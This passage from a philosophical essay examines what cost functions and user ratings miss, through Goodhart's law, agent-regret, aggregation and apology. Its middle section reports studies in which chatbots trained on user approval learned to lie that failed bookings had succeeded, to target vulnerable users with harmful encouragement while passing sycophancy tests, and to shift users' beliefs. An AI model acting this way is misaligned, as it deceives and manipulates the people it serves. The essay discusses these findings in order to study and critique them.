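| Lower expectations | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Soothe people afterwards | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Discourage complaints | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

All four score 100, so the city pays the same for each, but their costs to the operator differ. Gentler braking might require two extra buses to keep to the timetable, while moving the complaint form three menus deeper in the app is almost free. The operator needn't be cynical for the form to end up hidden, because a program that tries small changes to the app and keeps whatever lowers the score would hide the form by itself. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being a good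 one when people make it a target.

Lowering expectations and soothing people can both do some good. A true warning that the next stretch is rough spares some passengers a fright and gives them time to hold on, and a sincere apology can shorten someone's distress. But an exaggerated warning raises the score just as much as a true one, and neither reduces the number of people thrown forward in their seats.

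### Models trained on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

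In another setting, simulated users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted. Even when these vulnerable users were only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while advising everyone else properly. An average rating would hardly show this. Scores on standard sycophancy tests also changed little, and didn't change at all for the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users.

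Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but had little effect on its behaviour. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

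These experiments show what such training can produce, but not how often it does so with real people. In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three similar settings. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting but more when they gave general advice or discussed politics. Telling the general-advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation in that setting. The simulated users also gave higher ratings for harmless behavior, such as asking them questions, so exploitation was one way to raise ratings but not the only one. The largest model was small by current standards, and nobody has shown which pattern the leading models would follow.

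### What real ratings miss

Evidence from real users is less dramatic but more worrying for the error test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

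The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and so did conversations in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it had drafted, and many of these users said they regretted what they had done.

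Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that people notice, but not harm that changes what they believe. If a chatbot persuades someone that the police are watching them, they may be grateful for the warning. The comparison is limited because only some users rate conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score responses in training. Its scores neither favoured nor penalised the risky responses much, so a company's training signal can be better than its raw ratings.

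Ratings also leave out everyone who isn't in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed an interpersonal conflict with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The other person in the conflict is affected too, but doesn't get to rate the chatbot.

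*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of 11 models, which supported whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of moral conflicts. If a cyclist and a driver asked about the same close pass, each could be told that the other was to blame. Both might be pleased, but the system wouldn't have represented what either is owed.

### When the system changes its judge

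Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the difficulty into mathematical form. Designers usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the system tries to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues let them change. In simplified form, a system that tries to please people at every moment maximises

$$U = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

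Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $R$ is how the person rates it. The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for the person's state of mind at that time, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change $\theta$, which can in turn affect every later rating.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. After three steps the total is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. A system that plans at least that far ahead will convert Bob, and he will be satisfied with the result.

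The obvious fixes also have problems. If the system always uses Bob's original preferences, it can't respect a change of mind he makes for good reasons. If it uses his final preferences, it has even more freedom to manipulate him. Banning all influence would rule out even the kind a good teacher or therapist has. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that allows the system to act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree, so under this rule the system does nothing. Each of the eight either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

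Jon Elster discussed an older version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's present preferences count, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and argued that satisfying them is a poor standard of justice, since people can come to want less simply because they can't get more. He distinguished this from learning through experience and from deliberately changing one's own desires.

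In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the widows. Yet widows tended to be worse off for food and medical care. A relief programme that allocated help according to these reports would have sent most of it to the men.

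One can object that this gives officials an excuse to ignore contented people. A widow who says she is well may know something about her life that Sen doesn't. The objection is serious if an official has to decide whether her preferences are really her own. It is less serious when an operator has caused the change and benefits from it, because then we can examine the operator's conduct instead of people's minds. People also get used to lasting harm when nobody is trying to lower their expectations, as some residents under a flight path do. The bus case is different because the operator earns more when passengers expect less.

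A chatbot can have a similar effect on what people expect from companionship. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who thought the chatbot's flattery did people no good, but added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

### Evidence the system can't rewrite

The earlier columns of the bus table may provide better evidence. The operator's score comes from the last column, and each earlier column is harder for the operator to improve by managing people's reactions.

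Sensors on the buses can count hard stops, which separates gentler braking from the other three methods. But if the city then paid by the sensor count, the buses might learn to brake just below the threshold. Using the count as an audit that the program never trains on would be safer. Sensors on a bus also can't measure some harms, such as a broken promise, and the sycophancy tests in Williams and colleagues' study missed much of what the models had learned.

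An outside body could survey a random sample of passengers, including those who never complained. It would find that hiding the form had left 400 people distressed, not 200. An independent complaints office would also help because, like the outside body, it gains nothing from a low number. But neither would reveal that some passengers had lowered their expectations, because those passengers really are less distressed.

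Another option is to ask people later, when they know how things turned out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with shopping chatbots. When simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot falsely said two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When the customers learned the likely outcome of a purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value both rose. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

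It works best when the outcome is obvious, as with a television. Someone who has adopted a false belief may never discover the mistake, and a bus passenger's distress will have faded by next month whatever the driver did. Carroll and colleagues show that planning further ahead can discourage clickbait, which eventually loses a website its readers' trust, but can also make slow influence such as Bob's conversion worthwhile.

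Hard limits, such as a maximum noise level at every home at night, don't depend on anyone's reaction. The city could cap the number of hard stops, and a developer could prevent a chatbot from confirming a booking unless the booking tool has confirmed it. But somebody has to think of the harm in advance. For example, a rule against false confirmations wouldn't stop a chatbot from talking people out of their trips.

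Once a system has changed what people expect, believe or bother to report, it can't pass the error test on their answers alone, however carefully the operator collects them. The city could partly address this by choosing a few routes at random where the operator may not send soothing messages or warnings, then comparing how passengers on those routes and the others respond to equally hard stops. If passengers who get the messages report less distress, the messages are changing the reports without making the ride any gentler. The city could then describe the messages to passengers on the routes without them and ask whether they would want to receive them.

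## The lorry driver who kills a child

If the city got honest answers from every bus passenger, it would still have to decide what to do with them. Adding them up in a cost function could be a mistake even if every number were accurate. Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981) describes a useful test case in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child.

### Agent-regret

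Anyone who hears about the accident can regret it, in the sense of thinking how much better things would be if it hadn't happened. Williams thought the driver would feel a different kind of regret, which he called agent-regret. People can feel it only about their own past actions, or at most about actions they see themselves as having taken part in. The driver regrets that he killed the child, and a passenger who saw the same accident from the next seat has no such act to regret.

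Agent-regret also differs from remorse, because a person who feels remorse accepts blame. The driver in Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014) is blameless. He was sober and attentive, drove at a safe speed, and had kept the lorry in good repair. He may still want to apologise to the parents or do something for them.

Friends will tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, and Williams thought they were right to. They are trying to get him to see the death more as a spectator would, but they would have doubts about him if he did so too easily. If he remarked at the roadside that it was very sad, that he had been under the speed limit, and that he had a delivery at four, people would wonder what was wrong with him even if everything he said was true.

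Sussman points out that this is odd, because it means thinking less of someone for seeing the facts clearly. One explanation is that agent-regret is a mistake that decent people make, so a driver who doesn't make it probably cares too little about hurting others. Williams rejected this explanation and thought that any idea of rationality that ruled out agent-regret would be insane. Sussman finds Williams's argument less decisive than Williams did, but agrees that agent-regret can be rational.

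A real case suggests that consolation can go wrong. Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses Patricia, whom Alice Gregory interviewed for the New Yorker. The sun blinded Patricia while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Her friends kept telling her it was "just an accident", which made her angry, and she wrote to the state's attorney asking him to lock her up. Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault, and suggests that she wanted people to recognise that she had done something. "Just an accident" can make the death sound like something that merely happened near her. Punishing her would at least have acknowledged that she killed someone, but it would also have falsely implied that she had done wrong.

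Money doesn't always settle agent-regret either. Williams proposed asking whether the driver's unease would go away if he learned that an insurer had paid the victim. If so, he regards the damage as a cost that had to fall on somebody, which is reasonable for a dented car. After killing a child, he may feel that he has to do something himself, even though nothing he does can make up for the death. Sussman compares this to insulting a student, where an official statement from the head of department can't replace one's own apology. If the driver only wanted to lighten the parents' burden, a common insurance fund would do it better by spreading the cost among more people.

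### What a cost function could record

A haulage company's software could record that a child died, that the lorry hit the child and that the driver was not at fault. Decision theorists even have a quantity called regret, which compares what someone did with the best thing they could have done, given what actually happened:

$$r = C(a, s) - \min_{a'} C(a', s)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $s$ is what happened on the road, and $a'$ ranges over the alternatives. If a child's death loses 1,000,000 points and stopping for a minute beforehand would have lost 1, then $r$ is 999,999. A clerk in the insurance office who works out $r$ gets the same number as the driver, so $r$ can't explain how the driver's regret differs from the clerk's.

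Thomas Nagel, in his own *Moral Luck*, imagined a careless driver who had failed to have his brakes checked. If that contributes to a child's death, he will blame himself for the death, although he would have blamed himself only slightly if no child had run out. A program that scores decisions by their expected cost scores the careless driver differently from the careful one, but it gives the same score to two drivers who skipped the same check, even if only one of them killed someone.

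Williams said that people who regret how they made an ordinary decision express that regret by resolving to think better next time. Someone who thought well and was unlucky has nothing to learn. Similarly, if an automated lorry was following the best available plan when the child ran out, its engineers may check the records, find nothing to correct and leave the settings alone. Agent-regret remains even when there is nothing to correct. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* (2024) asks what part such attitudes play in people's moral psychology, given that they concern past actions that nobody can repeat. A cost function does not include such attitudes, because it compares only actions that are still possible.

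The company could instead predict how much its drivers would suffer after a fatal accident and include that in its estimate of the harm. If it then replaced the drivers with software, the predicted distress would fall to zero and the same accident would score better. In one respect it is better, since nobody ends up like Patricia. But the formula treats the driver's absence as purely a gain, even though the parents have lost the person most likely to feel that he owed them something.

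### One agony and five million annoyances

The parents' grief and anger, and other people's reactions, seem easier to put into a formula. One objection is that a stronger feeling does not necessarily give someone a stronger claim. Scanlon made this point in "Preference and Urgency" with the example of a man who wants to build a monument to his god. His later example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) raises a further problem, about numbers.

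In Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though the injury won't get worse. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) joked in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, during that year's tournament, that the example might not work as an appeal to common moral convictions.

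Suppose that an extra hour of shocks counts as 100,000 points of distress for Jones and that missing fifteen minutes of the match counts as 1 point for each viewer. If the station adds up the points, it will leave Jones where he is once more than 100,000 people are watching. With five million viewers, the total for waiting is fifty times the total for rescuing him. Giving Jones a higher number only postpones the problem. If his suffering is $H$ and each viewer's annoyance is $h$, the viewers outweigh him whenever

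$$N > \frac{H}{h}$$

Weighing preferences by their intensity doesn't help Jones either. A fanatical viewer might sincerely prefer an hour of shocks to missing a penalty shoot-out. If only preferences counted, that viewer's claim to see the match would be at least as strong as Jones's claim to be rescued.

Some philosophers would accept that standard. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, believe that morality is essentially about welfare, and welfare about preferences, although they note that some people now consider this belief unsound and old-fashioned. They could add that it's arrogant to tell people which of their wishes matter. That is a fair warning about how officials treat people, but it is hard to believe that Jones should wait because the viewers are keen enough.

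A better reply is that a formula doesn't have to add up distress. The table shows how many viewers it takes to keep Jones waiting under each of four rules.

| Rule for comparing the options | Viewers needed to outweigh Jones |
|---|---|
| Add up the distress | More than 100,000 |
| Square each person's distress, then add | More than 10 billion |
| Compare only the worst-off person on each side | No number is enough |
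| Ignore anything less than a tenth as bad as the worst harm | No number is enough |

Squaring gives extra weight to severe suffering, and here it protects Jones against an audience larger than the world's population. The last two rules protect him completely, but they give odd results elsewhere. Under a rule based only on the worst-off person, we would spare one person 100,000 points of distress rather than spare a thousand people 99,999 each. The one-tenth rule avoids that result but has an abrupt cutoff. If one person faces 100,000 points, ten others facing 10,001 each can outweigh them, while a billion people facing 9,999 each are not counted at all.

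Philosophers still disagree about which rule is best, if any is. But Jones's case counts against adding up distress, not against using numbers. Scanlon didn't object to comparing people's losses, and he noted at the start of "Preference and Urgency" that people need some standard for comparing benefits and sacrifices when they ask whether shares are equal or defend a system of rights.

### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

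The figures of 100,000 and 1 were invented, and it is unclear how anyone could measure the real ones. Suppose Anna and Ben live under two possible flight paths and rate how bad each path would be.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **13** |
| Ben, with his ratings doubled | 18 | 10 |
| **New total** | **20** | **18** |

On the original ratings, route 1 does less harm. But if Ben feels everything twice as strongly as Anna and uses the same numbers, route 2 does less harm. We couldn't detect this difference in intensity from Ben's choices, because he prefers route 2 either way.

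Studying his choices more closely doesn't solve the problem. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out a numerical scale for one person from their choices between gambles, provided the choices are consistent. But if a set of numbers $u$ fits someone's choices, so does

$$u' = \alpha u + \beta$$

for any $\beta$ and any positive $\alpha$. The choice of $\beta$ doesn't matter when we compare totals, because it adds the same amount to both routes. The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the result, and the gambles don't determine it.

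One solution is to score each person's outcomes on the same scale, from 0 for that person's best available outcome to 1 for their worst. This treats people equally in one sense, but it would be disastrous for Jones. His hour of shocks would count as 1, and so would a viewer's missing fifteen minutes, so the losses of two viewers would outweigh his.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no scientific test could settle such comparisons, and that they depend on value judgements. Yet nobody doubts that Jones is worse off than a viewer. We can see his hand, we know what electric shocks do to people, and we know that most fans would give up the match to avoid them. This kind of evidence is good enough for large differences, but much less useful for telling whether Ben's 9 is worse than Anna's 8.

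Judging claims by what is at stake, such as pain, sleep or the use of a hand, has a practical advantage over judging them by how strongly people feel. A doctor can rank injuries without measuring the strength of each patient's feelings. The disadvantage is that somebody has to list what counts, and the list may fit unusual people badly. A stiff finger is a minor injury to most people but could end a violinist's career.

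### Counting other people's prejudice

Outrage raises another problem, because people are often outraged about things that don't affect their own lives. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets, from external preferences, about what other people get. In one of his examples, many citizens who aren't ill are racists who want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more.

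Suppose, using invented numbers, that the medicine would add 10 points to the black patient's welfare or 8 to the white patient's, and that a hundred racists would each gain 0.05 points of pleasure if the white patient got it. Giving it to the white patient then produces $8 + 100 \times 0.05 = 13$ points, compared with 10 for the black patient. Under the formula, the white patient gets the medicine, although he needs it less, because other people have contempt for the black patient.

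Dworkin thought well-meaning external preferences also distort the result. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, he argued, the swimmers' wishes count twice. H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that this isn't double counting, because each person's preference still counts only once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but his objection doesn't make the racists' preferences a good reason to withhold medicine.

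An engineer can answer the objection about prejudice by filtering the inputs. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A filter based on his list would remove the racists' spite, but it might also remove the resentment of a cyclist whom a company had knowingly put at risk. Dropping all external preferences would remove the public's indignation on behalf of David Dao along with the racism. Dworkin wouldn't have minded, because he wanted rights to protect people in Dao's position whether or not the public was on their side. To build a filter that keeps the right responses, the engineer has to judge which ones are justified, and can't do that from their intensity.

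Treating outrage as a cost also makes wrongness depend on how people react. If an airport breaks its promise about early flights and nobody finds out, there is no outrage, so the formula records no wrong. An operator could also reduce the recorded wrong by managing people's reactions, as the bus company did with its complaint form. The order of explanation seems backwards too, since the villagers' belief that the airport did wrong by breaking its promise is what makes them outraged.

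A program can avoid this by using outrage as evidence. If a hundred people complain about a lorry route, the software can pass the complaints to a reviewer, who investigates what they are about. The reviewer might find that the lorries pass a school at closing time, or that residents object to the drivers' ethnicity. Only the first is a reason to move the route, even if people are equally angry in both cases. It seems sensible to use the number of complaints to decide what to investigate first.

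### Exchanges that people refuse

Sometimes people respond by refusing to compare two things at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied "taboo trade-offs", which set something people regard as sacred against something ordinary, such as money. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. They judged a director harshly for spending the money on other needs. They also thought worse of a director who saved Johnny after long thought than of one who saved him quickly.

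When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, participants instead admired a director who took a long time to decide. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice like this, between two lives, a tragic trade-off. So people object to weighing a child's life against a budget, but not to every hard choice about lives. A planning program that gives deaths and minutes weights in the same formula makes the kind of comparison they object to on every trip, even if it always chooses the safer route.

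Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave a reason to think that such refusals can make sense. Many people would be indignant if offered money to spend a month away from their spouse, yet might take a job that keeps them away for a month, even if it paid the same amount. They reject the exchange itself, and being unwilling to make it is part of what it means to be married to someone. Dao may also have been rejecting the exchange rather than the price when he refused on Flight 3411.

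The best reply is that people can't avoid making these comparisons, even when they don't notice them. The $1 million might have bought equipment that would save three other children. Tetlock (2003) himself argued that people often welcome having a taboo trade-off redescribed as a tragic or routine one, which suggests that they object partly to the wording. Refusing to choose also endangers anyone the formula leaves out, because a missing term has the same effect as a weight of zero. The taxi's first cost function had no term for the cyclist's fear, so that fear had no effect on what the taxi did.

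A council that refuses to put a price on a child's life still reveals something like one through its spending. Suppose it pays £2 million for a crossing that it expects to prevent one death, but turns down a £10 million underpass that would also prevent one. Those choices suggest a price between the two figures. If it also turns down a £1 million crossing that would prevent a death, it has rejected a cheaper way to prevent a death than the one it paid for. The council could spot this mistake more easily if it wrote the figures down.

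Drivers accept similar trade-offs. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a lower national speed limit would save lives, but that most people find the higher limit acceptable because it is convenient. If so, many small conveniences can apparently outweigh some deaths. A defender of Scanlon can answer that a speed limit exposes nearly everyone to a small risk for a shared benefit, whereas Jones is already in agony while other people watch football. That difference is real, but it will mean little to parents whose child dies on the road.

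The council's choices don't show that it thinks a child is worth between £2 million and £10 million, either. A family that spends £4,000 on a funeral hasn't valued the dead person at £4,000. The implied figure describes a pattern in the spending and is useful for finding inconsistencies, but it needn't be anybody's reason for spending the money.

An engineer can also program a refusal. The simplest way is to give safety absolute priority, so that the lorry compares routes by the risk of killing someone and considers time only if the risks are equal. But two real routes almost never have equal risks, so the lorry would take a three-hour detour to cut the risk from 1.0001 to 1.0000 in ten million. If it were allowed to stay in the depot, it would never leave, because that is safer than any route. A more practical rule excludes every trip with a risk above some limit, say one in ten million,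 and considers time only among the rest. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and if a country's lorries made 50 million trips a year at exactly that risk, they would kill about five people.

Numbers can therefore encode many of the moral views that people raise as objections to using them. If someone can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, we can always give the options scores in the same order. But the scores may record only the ranking, not the reasons for it. For example, a lorry that never drives past the school at closing time behaves the same way whether the constraint is there because of the children, a court order or a neighbour's complaints.

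### Managing resentment

A perfect ranking of actions might still leave something out, because the parents of the dead child may want an answer as well as a good decision. Strawson criticised philosophers who justify blame and punishment only by how well these practices regulate behaviour. He called this the wrong sort of basis for the practices as people understand them, and his point applies to apologies too.

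Suppose a haulage company's software calculates that a letter of apology lowers the expected legal costs of a fatal accident from £90,000 to £50,000. The company sends the letter, but wouldn't have if apologies raised the costs. The letter might comfort the parents until they discovered how the company had chosen it, and then they would have good reason to be angrier than before. According to Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves acknowledging that one's attitude might properly be resented and giving that attitude up, and a company that chooses a letter for its effect on costs does neither.

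Strawson also thought that three kinds of response belong together. People resent what others do to them, feel indignation about what others do to third parties, and feel guilt about what they do themselves. He connected all three to a demand for goodwill, which people make of others on their own behalf, of others on behalf of third parties, and of themselves. The company's software might predict the parents' resentment and the neighbours' indignation very accurately. The company could learn from this what other people demand of it, but it would still have to decide what to demand of itself.

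Someone who prefers numbers can reply that managing resentment doesn't stop anyone from answering it. Strawson admitted that the objective attitude and ordinary involvement are "not altogether exclusive", and that people sometimes use the objective attitude as an aid to policy. A hospital manager can study complaint statistics in the morning and write a sincere apology in the afternoon. It also isn't clear why the two attitudes conflict as much as they do. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to explain the conflict and considered his attempt a failure, and Strawson did not take the problem up again. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's position as "avowedly consequentialist", which would make it odd to use him against everyone who cares about the effects of blame.

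This reply defeats the view that a company shouldn't measure resentment. A company that knows its lorries frighten people can slow them down before anyone has to complain. But the reply works because the hospital manager writes the letter as well as studying the statistics. If the statistics also determine whether the hospital apologises, and to whom, the patients are again being managed.

### Repairing the formula and answering the parents

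In one of Sussman's examples, a doctor rightly leaves one patient waiting in order to treat several others. She may still owe him extra effort in future, which a formula could account for. She may also owe him things that call for a person, namely an explanation and, if he protests, a hearing.

A hospital's software could handle the extra effort. Sussman suggests that a person's claim to help could grow stronger each time others are helped first. Suppose Bob's need is 5 and another patient's is 6, so Bob waits, and the software then raises the weight on his needs from 1 to 1.25. If the same needs recur, Bob's counts as 6.25 and he goes first. Squared harms, filtered inputs and limits on risk are similar repairs. Each changes which action the software chooses, and people can argue about whether the new choices are better.

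The explanation is different, because its value depends partly on who gives it. A language model could probably explain the hospital's reasons clearly, and perhaps more patiently than a tired doctor. But the patient may want to tell the person who passed him over that she got it wrong, and have her consider his objection. She can defend the decision, admit a mistake or promise to do something differently, and he can hold her to the promise.

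An AI system can produce the words of a promise, but at present someone else has to keep it. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he took the case to a tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him, which the chatbot could not have done.

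If an automated lorry kills a child through no fault of its makers, the parents may still ask why it was driving at that speed on that street. It was doing so because particular people chose and approved a limit on risk. The company can tell the parents who they were, arrange a meeting, and give those who chose the limit the power to change it. Those who chose it might feel some agent-regret, since Williams allowed that people can feel it about actions they see themselves as taking part in.

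It is less clear how much of the parents' anger a faultless person should have to accept. As Wojtowicz explains, Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie both argue that the driver should accept some of it for the parents' sake. A careless driver gives them someone to be furious with and perhaps forgive later, and a careful driver could do something similar. Wojtowicz worries that this comes too close to treating the driver as a wrongdoer, and looks to tort law and restorative justice for better ways to respond. At a restorative justice meeting, an engineer could tell the parents that the lorry had braked as she designed it to, that she had thought the design was safe enough, and that it had killed their child. She wouldn't have to admit to a fault that wasn't hers, and the parents wouldn't have to forgive her.
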